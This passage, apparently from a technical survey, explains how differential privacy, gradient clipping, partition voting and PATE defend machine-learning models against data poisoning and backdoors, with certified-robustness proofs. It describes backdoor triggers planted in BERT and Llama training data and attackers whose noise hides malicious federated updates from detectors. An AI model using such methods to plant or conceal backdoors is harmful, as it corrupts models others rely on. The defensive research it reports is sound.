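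| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 95.7% | 94.7% | 0.24 | −0.50 to 2.1 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 95.7% | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0.01 to 5.0 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 5.7 | 1.1 to 21.1 |

The private models were more vulnerable than undefended ones at every ε, and more so as privacy became stronger. A simpler artificial dataset gave the same pattern, with median factors of 4.3, 2.0 and 1.2. Friendly fire also increased with privacy. At T = 0.1, its median on MNIST rose from 19 per cent at ε = 2 to 37 per cent at ε = 0.5. With clipping alone, the median was at most 3 per cent, even at the lower threshold of 0.01.

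In a test with only 20 targets, clipping beat standard training for 10 of them at C = 0.4, 12 at C = 0.2 and 9 at C = 0.1. At C = 0.05, it was worse than no defence for the median target. The test supports the claim that moderate clipping often helps, but it hardly shows that clipping is a reliable defence.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Ma, Zhu and Hsu, which compares a private model only with the same model before poisoning. Suppose poisoning raises an undefended model's loss on the target from 0.02 to 0.07, and a private model's loss from 0.60 to 0.61. The private model's loss has barely changed, although with five poisoned records at ε = 0.5 the theorem would have allowed it to grow by a factor of up to 12. Yet V is (0.61 − 0.02)/(0.07 − 0.02), or about 12, because the private model was already much worse on this example before poisoning.

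V counts the accuracy lost to noise together with the damage from poisoning, so a median V of 27 doesn't mean that the attacker gained 27 times as much. Oprea and Jagielski defend this choice by arguing that if a model misclassifies a point, it doesn't matter whether privacy or poisoning was responsible. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to adopt private training as a defence. As they acknowledge, the theorem's comparison is more useful if a law already requires private training.

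They also found that noise does the most harm to the examples most vulnerable to poisoning, which are often the unusual ones. The more a single poisoned point raised the loss on an example, the less often private models classified it correctly, with a correlation of −0.83 on MNIST and −0.96 on the artificial data.

The experiment does not show whether noise adds anything to clipping, though. Objective perturbation and clipped gradient descent are different training methods, and Oprea and Jagielski did not run DP-SGD with its noise switched on. They showed that one kind of noise without clipping is a poor defence and that clipping without noise is sometimes a decent one. Finding out whether noise helps would require a test that varies both noise and clipping in the same method.

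### Backdoors in text

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, ran such a test on backdoors. They poisoned less than 0.5 per cent of each dataset by putting the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of training texts and giving those texts a false label. They measured the attack's success as the share of test texts classified into the attacker's class with the trigger, minus the share classified there without it.

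For BERT, a pre-trained language model, the attack on film reviews succeeded 91 per cent of the time without a defence. Clipping alone, with C = 0.00001, reduced the success rate to zero, while accuracy fell from 88 to 85 per cent. Noise alone, with a multiplier of 0.01, reduced that rate to 4 per cent and left accuracy at 86 per cent. So either could stop this attack by itself, which counts against the view that only clipping matters.

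Milder settings worked better in combination. On film reviews, the attack's success rate was 50 per cent with a clipping limit of 0.0001 alone and 91 per cent with a noise multiplier of 0.005 alone. With both, the success rate fell to 34 per cent and accuracy was 87 per cent. On descriptions of Wikipedia entries, the success rate was over 99 per cent with either setting alone and 45 per cent with both.

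Xu and colleagues do not report an ε for any of these models. Noise multipliers of 0.005 or 0.01 are far too small for a useful privacy guarantee, and noise without clipping gives no guarantee at all, because nothing limits what one example can contribute. The settings that worked well against backdoors therefore provided no useful privacy guarantee, as in the experiments by Hong and colleagues.

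The defence was weakest on TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions. For BERT, clipping at C = 0.000001 left the attack's success rate at 95 per cent. The rate fell to 16 per cent only with a tighter limit, which also reduced accuracy to 62 per cent. Clipping and noise together lowered the success rate to 31 per cent, with accuracy at 87 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the undefended model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the defence was weaker here because the trigger makes up a larger share of a short sentence. Private training also took longer, averaging about 29 passes over the data, compared with 9 for ordinary training.

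The most informative recent test uses a much larger model and a proper privacy guarantee. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, a software library for studying how defences affect attacks they were not designed for, fine-tuned a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its 67,349 training records included between 6 and 3,367 that contained a meaningless trigger and the attacker's label. These are the attack's success rates:

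| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

This confirms the main pattern in Hong and colleagues' results, that DP-SGD works against a few poisoned examples but fails against many. It also shows that a model can stay fairly accurate under strong privacy. Accuracy was 95.8 per cent for a clean model without private training, about 94 per cent at ε = 8, and between 88 and 90 per cent at ε = 1. Accuracy probably held up partly because Waheed and colleagues started from a pre-trained model and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the noise affected far fewer of them.

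Waheed and colleagues relate the decline in protection to group privacy, but that bound is far too loose to explain the numbers. With 67 records and ε = 1, it allows the attacker's chance of success to grow by a factor of e^67, or about 10²⁹, so it guarantees nothing, even though the attack succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. They also offer a better explanation, that clipping and noise can suppress 67 poisoned records because they are outliers, while 3,367 form a small population of their own with a shared gradient direction.

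Reducing ε from 8 to 1 requires considerably more noise, yet it improved protection by less than two percentage points at 67 poisoned records and by under five at 673. This would make sense if clipping provided most of the protection, since both versions clip. However, Waheed and colleagues did not train a model with clipping alone, so their test can't show whether it did. They also tested a defence that deletes words that seem out of place. It held the attack's success rate to about 8 per cent at every amount of poison and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. A defence built for this kind of trigger can thus withstand far more poison than DP-SGD, although a trigger that reads like normal text might get past it.

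For privacy, noise seems to matter more than clipping. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models would reproduce canaries, which are strings planted in the training data a chosen number of times. In one model, clipping alone cut the share of canaries extracted from 47 to 5 per cent at five occurrences, and from 88 to 41 per cent at ten. But it made almost no difference for VaultGemma at fifty occurrences, and for Gemma-3 it raised extraction from 62 to 83 per cent. Adding noise had a larger and more consistent effect on extraction. A developer who dropped the noise because clipping had stopped a backdoor would risk exposing the training text.

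Noise also makes it possible to prove robustness, a benefit that attack experiments can't measure. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, derives poisoning certificates from DP-SGD's privacy guarantee, which requires the noise.

### Clipping whole users in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them, they train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back, called updates. An attacker who controls a participant can send any update. In a common attack, the attacker scales up a backdoored update so that it outweighs the others in the average. The natural defense is for the server to clip each participant's whole update, which limits the influence of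 each participant instead of each example.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares clipping alone with two forms of differential privacy. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their average, which protects each participant's entire dataset. In local differential privacy, each participant runs DP-SGD, which protects individual records. One experiment had 2,400 participants with 100 handwritten characters each. The server picked 24 participants in every round, including one attacker. The attacker's backdoor was a single changed pixel.

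| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping only, limit 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping only, limit 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping at 5 with slight noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 10% | under 70% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone, but for this dataset that depends on the clipping limit. Central differential privacy at ε = 3 looks much better than clipping at a limit of 5, but clipping at 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well and kept about 12 more points of accuracy. Noise did help when the clipping was loose. With the limit at 5, adding a little noise reduced the backdoor's success rate from 37 to 16 per cent.

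The benefit of noise was clearer on the other datasets. On CIFAR10, clipping alone at a limit of 10 reduced the backdoor's success from 90 to 26 per cent. Slight noise reduced it to 14 per cent, and central privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8 per cent, with accuracy at 78 per cent. When models classified tweets as positive or negative, the backdoor succeeded 43 per cent of the time with clipping alone and 15 per cent with central privacy at ε = 2.2. But the private model was right only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas the clipped model kept the original 80 per cent. The backdoor's failure in such an inaccurate model is little evidence that the defence works. It is also unclear whether tighter clipping would have closed the gap on these datasets, as it did for the handwritten characters.

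More attackers weakened every defence. With 100 participants, all taking part in every round, 50 attackers succeeded 98 per cent of the time without a defence, 47 per cent with clipping at 5, and 42 per cent with slight noise added. Central privacy at ε = 3 held 10 attackers to 20 per cent, more than three times the rate for the lone attacker in the larger experiment.

The local version has a further weakness, because it relies on the attacker's own device to add the noise. When attackers skipped this step and everyone else complied, the backdoor worked better than it did with no privacy protection. The noise weakens what the model learns from honest participants but not what it learns from the attacker. The forgers in the randomised surveys exploited the same weakness.

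Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, confirm that private training weakens backdoors only when there are few attackers. In one experiment, with 30 participants in each round and noise in everyone's updates, the backdoor succeeded 41 per cent of the time with two attackers, 82 per cent with four and 97 per cent with six. With two attackers whose updates had no noise, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

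They also found that noise can hide malicious updates from detectors, which the earlier studies had missed. Many federated systems use detectors that discard unusual updates. When six attackers left out the noise, one detector removed 96 per cent of their malicious updates, and the backdoor mostly failed. When the attackers added the required noise, the same detector removed none of their updates, and the backdoor succeeded 96 per cent of the time. As in the example with a million parameters, the noise can be much longer than the malicious push, so individual updates look alike even though the pushes still add up in the average.

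A server can instead replace the average with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a group as well as that of each member. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) studies methods that clip the gradients, add noise for privacy, and combine the participants' contributions with a rule based on the median of each coordinate. In its experiments, the attackers swap the labels of handwritten digits, so that a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. Clipping and noise protect privacy in such a system, while the median is meant to resist a coordinated minority.

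## Why does voting among separately trained models help with both?

Clipping limits how much each example can change a model, but all the examples affect the same model, so a large enough group can still change it substantially. With voting, the developer splits the data into N parts that share no records, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every prediction. Each record then affects only one model, and even if it changes that model completely, it can change at most one vote on each prediction. Privacy and poisoning researchers separately developed guarantees based on this design, a few years apart.

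### The vote-gap rule

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses voting to produce poisoning certificates, which are proofs that a prediction survives any poisoning of up to a stated number of training points. They use a hash function to assign each record to a part of the training set. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder. Because the result depends only on the record, inserting or deleting one record never moves another. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. A part that the attacker hasn't touched then always produces the same model.

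Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The worst thing a poisoned record can do is switch one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The prediction is therefore safe against R insertions or deletions if

n₁ − n₂ > 2R

If the winner has 61 votes against 30, it leads by 31, so the certificate covers 15 changes. After 15 switched votes the winner still leads 46 to 45, but a sixteenth could reverse the result. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the new version may go to a different part, so the certificate covers only 7 altered records.

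The proof doesn't depend on how the models learn, so it holds for neural networks. It also applies to inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, so *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoors among the attacks that voting can stop, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

Voting would work particularly well against the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which defeated clipping with copies of only three images. Identical images have the same hash, so the copies would go to at most three parts and change at most three votes. An attacker who knew about the hash could spread the copies across more parts by changing a pixel or two in each.

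Levine and Feizi's original results show how the number of parts affects accuracy and robustness. The median certificate is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half the test images have a correct and certified prediction.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
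| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, a vote among models that are each right only half the time can be right 93 per cent of the time, probably because their mistakes are spread over many wrong digits. CIFAR10 is harder, and its best median certificate covers nine of the 50,000 training images.

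### Better certificates

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improved the rule by letting models share data. Finite Aggregation trains d times as many models on overlapping sets, so each model trains on 1/N of the data and each record reaches d models. Poisoning a record can do less damage if those models already disagree. Suppose four models train on a record, and two vote "cat", one "dog" and one "bird". Poisoning that record can cut the lead of "cat" over "dog" by at most 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, compared with 8 if all four had voted "cat". On CIFAR10 with N = 50 and d = 32, the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent, but the method needed 1,600 models instead of 50.

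Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that its majority vote also withstands a limited number of poisoned examples, and that no larger number can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the models learn. On MNIST, bagging had certified correct predictions for 91.1 per cent of test images against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. Deep Partition Aggregation with 1,200 parts reached 92.1 per cent against 100 insertions or deletions. But each modified example counts as two changes under that method, and against 200 changes it reached only about 86 per cent.

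Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR10, using fixed parts certified over 46 per cent of test images against 10 poisoned examples, compared with under 40 per cent for random samples. Certificates from random samples also have a small chance of being wrong, because a finite number of models can only estimate the vote over all possible samples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random choice with a hash to limit how many models each poisoned record reaches. They also calculated how many predictions a single attack can change at once, whereas the other certificates let the attacker choose a different set of poisoned records for every test image.

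*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random samples with noise on the examples and labels. The framework includes Jia and colleagues' certificate as a special case and can also account for limits on how much an attacker alters each example.

Language models need a different kind of certificate because some changes to their output are harmless rewordings and others are dangerous instructions. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore also count how many records an attacker must poison to produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 61 models vote for "approve", 30 for "accept" and none for "delete". Switching 16 votes can make "accept" win, but making "delete" win takes 31. Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's calls to outside tools against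 attackers who modify up to 0.5 per cent of the data. Against practical backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. But generating text this way is slow because every model must vote on every token.

### Adding noise to the vote

A plain vote has no randomness, so it is not private. If 250 models trained on patients' records split 126 to 124 between two diagnoses, changing one patient's record could produce a tie and change the published answer.

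*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). The separately trained models, called teachers, vote on the class of an input. A program adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each class's vote count and reveals only the class with the highest noisy count.

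On neighbouring datasets, all the teachers but one are identical. If that teacher switches its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The noise limits the effect of each change to a factor of e^γ, so the two together change the probability of any set of noisy counts by at most a factor of e^(2γ). Choosing the highest count uses no further private data, so each answer is 2γ-differentially private. With a noise scale of 20, γ is 0.05 and each answer has an ε of 0.1.

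The guarantee holds no matter how much the affected teacher changes, so if all of one person's records go to the same teacher, the same noise protects them all together. Even for Wu's Netflix user with 200 ratings, the factor would remain e^(2γ).

Each answer uses up some privacy, though. By a standard formula, 100 answers at this noise scale have a total ε of 5.8 (with δ = 0.00001), and 1,000 answers have a total of about 26 (with δ = 0.000001). Papernot and colleagues proved that the total is much lower when the teachers mostly agree. With two classes and a gap of g votes, the chance that noise reverses the result is

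(2 + γg) / (4e^(γg))

If 200 teachers vote one way and 50 the other, this chance is 0.13 per cent, and switching one vote raises it only to 0.14 per cent. An observer almost always sees the same answer with or without the switch, and so learns almost nothing. At 130 votes to 120, switching one vote raises the chance from 38 to 40 per cent, so the observer learns more. By taking the actual gaps between vote counts into account, Papernot and colleagues reduced the total ε from 5.8 to 2.04 for 100 answers about MNIST, and from 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 answers about SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

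These lower values depend on the private data, so publishing them exactly would leak information, as publishing the median's local sensitivity would. Papernot and colleagues do not include in their figures the noise needed to publish ε safely, but they report that its scale is less than 0.5 for MNIST and less than 1.0 for SVHN.

To keep privacy loss from growing with every future prediction, PATE uses the teachers' noisy answers to label public images, then trains one more model, the student, on those images. Users query only the student, so the privacy loss stops growing once its training ends. The teachers must stay secret because, as *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains, their parameters come directly from the private data and could expose it even if their votes do not.

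With 250 teachers and 100 answers, the MNIST student was 98.0 per cent accurate, compared with 99.2 per cent for a model trained on all the data without privacy. The SVHN student reached 90.7 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent without privacy. Both students were more accurate than the noisy votes they learned from, because they also learned from unlabelled images.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often, and had the program give no answer when the teachers disagree. The program first adds noise to the leading answer's vote count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold, typically 60 to 80 per cent of the number of teachers. The check loses some privacy, but it avoids the answers that would lose the most, which are also the most likely to be wrong. On SVHN, the new student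 was 91.6 per cent accurate at ε = 4.96, an improvement on the original in both accuracy and privacy.

### What the vote gap buys

The same gap determines both guarantees. For 250 models and two classes, with noise of scale 20 and ties counted against the winner, the two compare as follows:

| Votes | Insertions or deletions that cannot change the plain vote | Chance that noise alone reverses the answer |
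|---|---|---|
| 200 to 50 | 74 | 0.13% |
| 150 to 100 | 24 | 9% |
| 130 to 120 | 4 | 38% |

A developer still has to choose which vote to publish, because publishing both would give up the privacy. The plain vote can certify any number of predictions, but it isn't private. Adding noise makes the vote private, but the noisy vote sometimes gives the wrong answer even without an attack, and every answer uses up part of the privacy budget.

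Adding noise to the vote preserves much of its resistance to poisoning. If the vote is 200 to 50, an attacker who inserts 20 records can narrow the gap from 150 votes to 110, which raises the chance of a reversed answer from 0.13 per cent to only 0.8 per cent. Refusing to answer when the vote is close should also help against poisoning, since close votes are the easiest to reverse, although Papernot and colleagues introduced this filter for privacy.

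No published system appears to report both a privacy guarantee and poisoning certificates for one voting ensemble. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the mathematics of privacy to certify the robustness of partition voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies both properties in one framework, but without voting. It bounds how far changes to the data can move a model's parameters during training.

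### Less data for each model

The drawback for both guarantees is that each model learns from only 1/N of the data. Adding models allows larger vote gaps, which can tolerate more noise or more poisoned records, but only while each model has enough data to vote correctly. The 250 MNIST teachers had 240 images each and averaged 84 per cent accuracy. The 2018 experiments used 65 million images of printed characters, enough for 5,000 teachers with 13,000 images each. Even so, the most private student reached only 73.2 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.84, compared with 82.2 per cent without privacy.

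For poisoning, this trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a dataset of m examples can tolerate only about m/n poisoned ones. Splitting the data into parts of n examples gives m/n votes, and an attacker has to change up to half of them to change the result. If the conjecture is true and each model learns from as few examples as possible, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

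Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less when only the labels need protection. Levine and Feizi also give a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. In this version, every model learns from all the images but only from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR10, accuracy was 89.0 per cent instead of 44.5, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) adapts PATE in the same way for data whose labels are private but whose inputs are not.

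Better proofs can also reduce the number of parts needed. The vote-gap rule assumes that a single poisoned record can change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels it takes to switch each model's vote, then finds the fewest that would reverse the result. Suppose nine models vote 7 to 2. The usual rule covers only two changed labels. If switching any one model takes at least 40, reversing the result takes at least 120, because three models must switch. On CIFAR10, the median number of changed labels withstood was up to 26.5 per cent higher with 10 parts and this method than with 1,000 parts and the usual rule. The method covers only attacks on labels, and its exact calculation applies to idealised,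 infinitely wide neural networks.

PATE's privacy proof also makes the pessimistic assumption that one record can change a teacher arbitrarily. Papernot and colleagues expected that stronger privacy guarantees might be possible for teachers whose learning algorithm is better understood.

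## Can privacy accounting prove that a prediction withstands poisoning?

Partition voting gives certificates because each record affects only one model. DP-SGD also makes certificates possible, because although each record can affect every model, it can do so only slightly. The developer trains many models on the same data, with fresh random batches and noise each time, and counts how many predict each label for a given input. Suppose 99 per cent of the models label a photograph "cat" and 1 per cent "dog". The privacy guarantee limits how far a given number of poisoned points can shift these shares. If "cat" would stay ahead after the largest shift the guarantee allows, no attack of that size can change the majority label.

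This is a form of randomised smoothing, which researchers first used against altered inputs. To classify a photograph, a program labels many noisy copies of it and takes the most common label. A small change to the photograph hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a label that wins by a wide margin. For poisoning, the training set takes the place of the photograph, and the randomness of training that of the noise.

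### From average accuracy to single predictions

Ma, Zhu and Hsu's theorem implies that if a private decision tree with ε = 0.05 misclassifies 4 per cent of test inputs on average, ten poisoned records can raise that average to at most 6.6 per cent. But the theorem bounds only the average, so it doesn't identify which predictions are safe. Rose and Oprea describe two extensions from 2023, one by Xie and colleagues, who studied a similar property in federated learning, and one by Liu and colleagues, who moved from overall accuracy to individual predictions.

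The simplest way to certify an individual prediction uses group privacy. If 1 per cent of the models vote "dog", R poisoned records can raise that share to at most e^(Rε) per cent. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as the "dog" share stays below 50 per cent, so Rε must be less than ln(50), or about 3.9. At ε = 0.15, the prediction is certified against up to 26 poisoned records.

### Using the whole privacy profile

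A developer usually states a privacy guarantee as one pair of numbers, such as ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.00001. But every method satisfies the definition for many pairs, because a larger δ allows a smaller ε. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest possible δ for each ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, May 2026) bases its certificates on the whole profile.

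Let X be the clean dataset, X′ a poisoned one, and δ_R the profile for datasets that differ by R changes. For any event B, the definition of differential privacy rearranges to

P(B | X′) ≥ e^(−ε) · (P(B | X) − δ_R(ε))

Suppose that on the clean data the leading label wins with probability at least p₁, and the runner-up with probability at most p₂. One can apply the inequality to the event that the leader wins, and again to the event that the runner-up doesn't. The leader stays ahead if the two lower bounds add up to more than 1:

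max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ_R(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ_R(ε)) > 1

The two maxima can occur at different values of ε, including negative ones, which are unusual in privacy research. Here, using a negative ε amounts to limiting how much the other labels can gain. When one label wins nearly every time, this gives a better bound than limiting how much that label can lose.

At ε = 0, the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > 2δ_R(0), which includes the vote-gap rule as a special case. Partition voting can be treated as a random process that picks one of the N models to answer. If each change affects one part, R changes affect at most R parts, so the process picks an affected model with probability at most R/N, and δ_R(0) = R/N. Multiplying the condition by N then gives n₁ − n₂ > 2R, the rule Levine and Feizi proved by counting votes. Saxena and colleagues also derive the rest of the profile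 for partition voting, which implies that no other value of ε would give a stronger certificate.

### Several poisoned points in one batch

For DP-SGD, the hard part is finding δ_R. Chaining the guarantee for one record R times is valid but wasteful, so Saxena and colleagues analyse the R changes together. Suppose the attacker adds r₊ examples and removes r₋. Each training step includes each example with a small probability γ, so the number of these examples in any one batch is random. In the worst case, they all push the sum of gradients in the same direction, each by the full clipping limit. Measured in units of that limit, the clean and poisoned versions of a step are then no easier to tell apart than these two mixtures of bell curves:

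P = Σᵢ Binomial(i; r₋, γ) · N(i, σ²)

Q = Σⱼ Binomial(j; r₊, γ) · N(−j, σ²)

Here Binomial(i; r, γ) is the probability that i of r examples are in the batch, and N(i, σ²) is a bell curve centred on i with standard deviation σ.

Training takes thousands of steps, so the program has to combine the comparisons from all of them. It does this using the privacy loss, the logarithm of how many times more likely an outcome is under one dataset than under the other. Losses from separate steps add up, and Saxena and colleagues use Google's differential privacy library to compute the distribution of their sum.

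They do this separately for each of the R + 1 ways to split R changes into additions and removals, then take the weakest resulting certificate. The attack that matters most may consist mostly of additions at one ε and mostly of removals at another, so a single profile for "any R changes" would combine the worst of both and describe an attacker stronger than any that can exist. Splitting the cases avoids this. For DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues show that the result is the best possible certificate for anyone who knows only the vote shares and the training procedure.

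They also found an error in the analysis by Liu and colleagues. When r poisoned examples land in the same batch, they can shift the sum of gradients by up to r times the clipping limit. The earlier proof accounted for the greater chance that a batch contains some poison, but it limited the total shift to that of a single example. The corrected bound uses the formula for one example, but raises the sampling probability from γ to 1 − (1 − γ)^r and lowers the noise multiplier from σ to σ/r. For ten poisoned examples with γ = 0.00256 and σ = 3, the sampling probability becomes 2.5 per cent and the noise multiplier 0.3. The earlier version left the multiplier at 3, so it could certify robustness to more poisoned points than the proof justified.

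The corrected bound is valid but pessimistic, because it treats any batch with at least one of the ten examples as if it contained all ten. Only about 0.03 per cent of batches would contain two or more. The binomial formula avoids this pessimism by using the true probability of each possible number of these examples in a batch.

### How many changes the certificates cover

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Saxena and colleagues trained for at least eight passes over the 50,000 images, with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches averaging 128 images. They observe that each step then behaves much like one that uses every image and adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, or about 1,170 times the clipping limit. Over the 3,125 steps of eight passes, R changes can shift the outcome by at most about 0.048R standard deviations of the accumulated noise.

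This makes it possible to estimate the certificates by hand. For a single record, the shift of 0.048 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, which is strong privacy. For R records, the leading label is safe if 0.048R is less than half the distance between p₁ and p₂, once both are converted to positions on a standard bell curve. The table gives the largest number of changes that each method covers:

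| Vote shares | DP-SGD, chaining ε = 0.15 | DP-SGD, all R changes together | Voting among 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 1% | 26 | 48 | 48 |
| 90% to 10% | 10 | 26 | 39 |
| 60% to 40% | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Much of the gain over chaining comes from accepting a larger δ. In the first row, chaining with ε = 0.07 and δ = 0.0016 would already cover about 40 changes. That pair would be worthless as a privacy guarantee, because a method that published each of 50,000 records in full with probability 0.0016 would satisfy it while exposing about 80 people. Such a δ can still work for a poisoning certificate, which only has to show that one label stays ahead of another.

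In this example, partition voting covers at least as many changes as DP-SGD when their vote shares are equal. The shares will usually differ, because each of the 100 models in a partition vote learns from about 500 images, while each DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 but with noise. Which method certifies more predictions therefore depends on how often each method's models agree.

Saxena and colleagues compared the two methods with ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. They used 100 parts for CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 for MNIST. They graphed certified accuracy against the number of changes, but did not tabulate the values or say which method was better. They did conclude that their accounting for DP-SGD improves on the older kind, which Liu and colleagues based on Rényi divergences, a less exact way to track privacy loss. Longer training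 weakens the certificates. In the hand calculation, training for 15 passes instead of 8 lowers the number of changes covered at 99 to 1 from 48 to about 35.

### Triggers in the test input

Saxena and colleagues account for the trigger in a backdoor attack by adding Gaussian noise to each test image and treating this noise as one more random step. The profile of this step describes how well the noise hides a trigger of limited size. They then use the same accounting to combine this profile with the one for training.

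For partition voting, the combined profile has a simple formula:

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_noise(ε)

With probability R/N, the process picks a model whose training data the attacker has changed, and the certificate counts its prediction as wrong. Otherwise, only the trigger can change the prediction. Suppose there are two classes and 100 parts, the attacker changes ten records, and the trigger is as large as the standard deviation of the noise. A label then needs over 60 per cent of the vote to withstand the poison alone, over 84 per cent to withstand the trigger alone, and about 89 per cent to withstand both.

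These certificates cover only faint triggers. In one MNIST experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each pixel, and the trigger's size is at most 0.2. Size here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change four pixels by 0.1 each. Turning a single black pixel white has a size of 1, so the one-pixel trigger in the experiments by Naseri and colleagues could be well outside the limit. More noise would cover larger triggers but make the images harder to classify.

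### Giving credit for small edits

The certificates for DP-SGD and partition voting allow a poisoned example to contain anything, but many attackers make only slight changes so that a person inspecting the data won't notice. Rose and Oprea built their framework to take advantage of this. For each model, it draws a random sample of the training data and adds noise to the sampled images and possibly to their labels. It also adds noise to the test image. The attacker has separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the size of each edit, the changes to labels and the size of the trigger.

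Rose and Oprea compare the clean and poisoned versions of this process using f-divergences, which measure the difference between two distributions by averaging some function f of the ratio of their probabilities. The privacy profile belongs to this family, and they note that its members are enough to give the strongest certificate. Bounds on these divergences limit how probability can be redistributed among the leading label, the runner-up and the rest. Their program covers every redistribution within those limits, and the certificate holds if the leading label stays ahead in all of them.

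One of their examples shows how sampling and noise work together. Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, so the number s of poisoned examples in its sample varies. Editing s images by at most a distance d each moves the sampled data by at most d√s in total, and Gaussian noise hides part of that movement. Averaging over s gives a bound on how much the attack can change the probability of any outcome:

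τ = Σₛ Binomial(s; k, poisoned fraction) · [2Φ(d√s/(2σ)) − 1]

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. Suppose 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, k = 100 and σ = 0.5. Without noise, or if edits can be any size, τ is 63 per cent, the chance that the sample contains any poison. No certificate is then possible, because the gap between the two labels would have to exceed 2τ, which is more than 100 percentage points. For edits of size 0.5, τ falls to 29 per cent, so a lead of 58 percentage points is enough. It rises to 48 per cent for edits of size 1 and 62 per cent for edits of size 2.

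The experiments support this. On MNIST with a noise level of 0.5, the certificates covered substantially more poison than sampling without noise when edits could be no larger than 1, but only slightly more when edits could be as large as 2. Rose and Oprea conclude that a developer who expects large edits should leave out the noise and rely on sampling.

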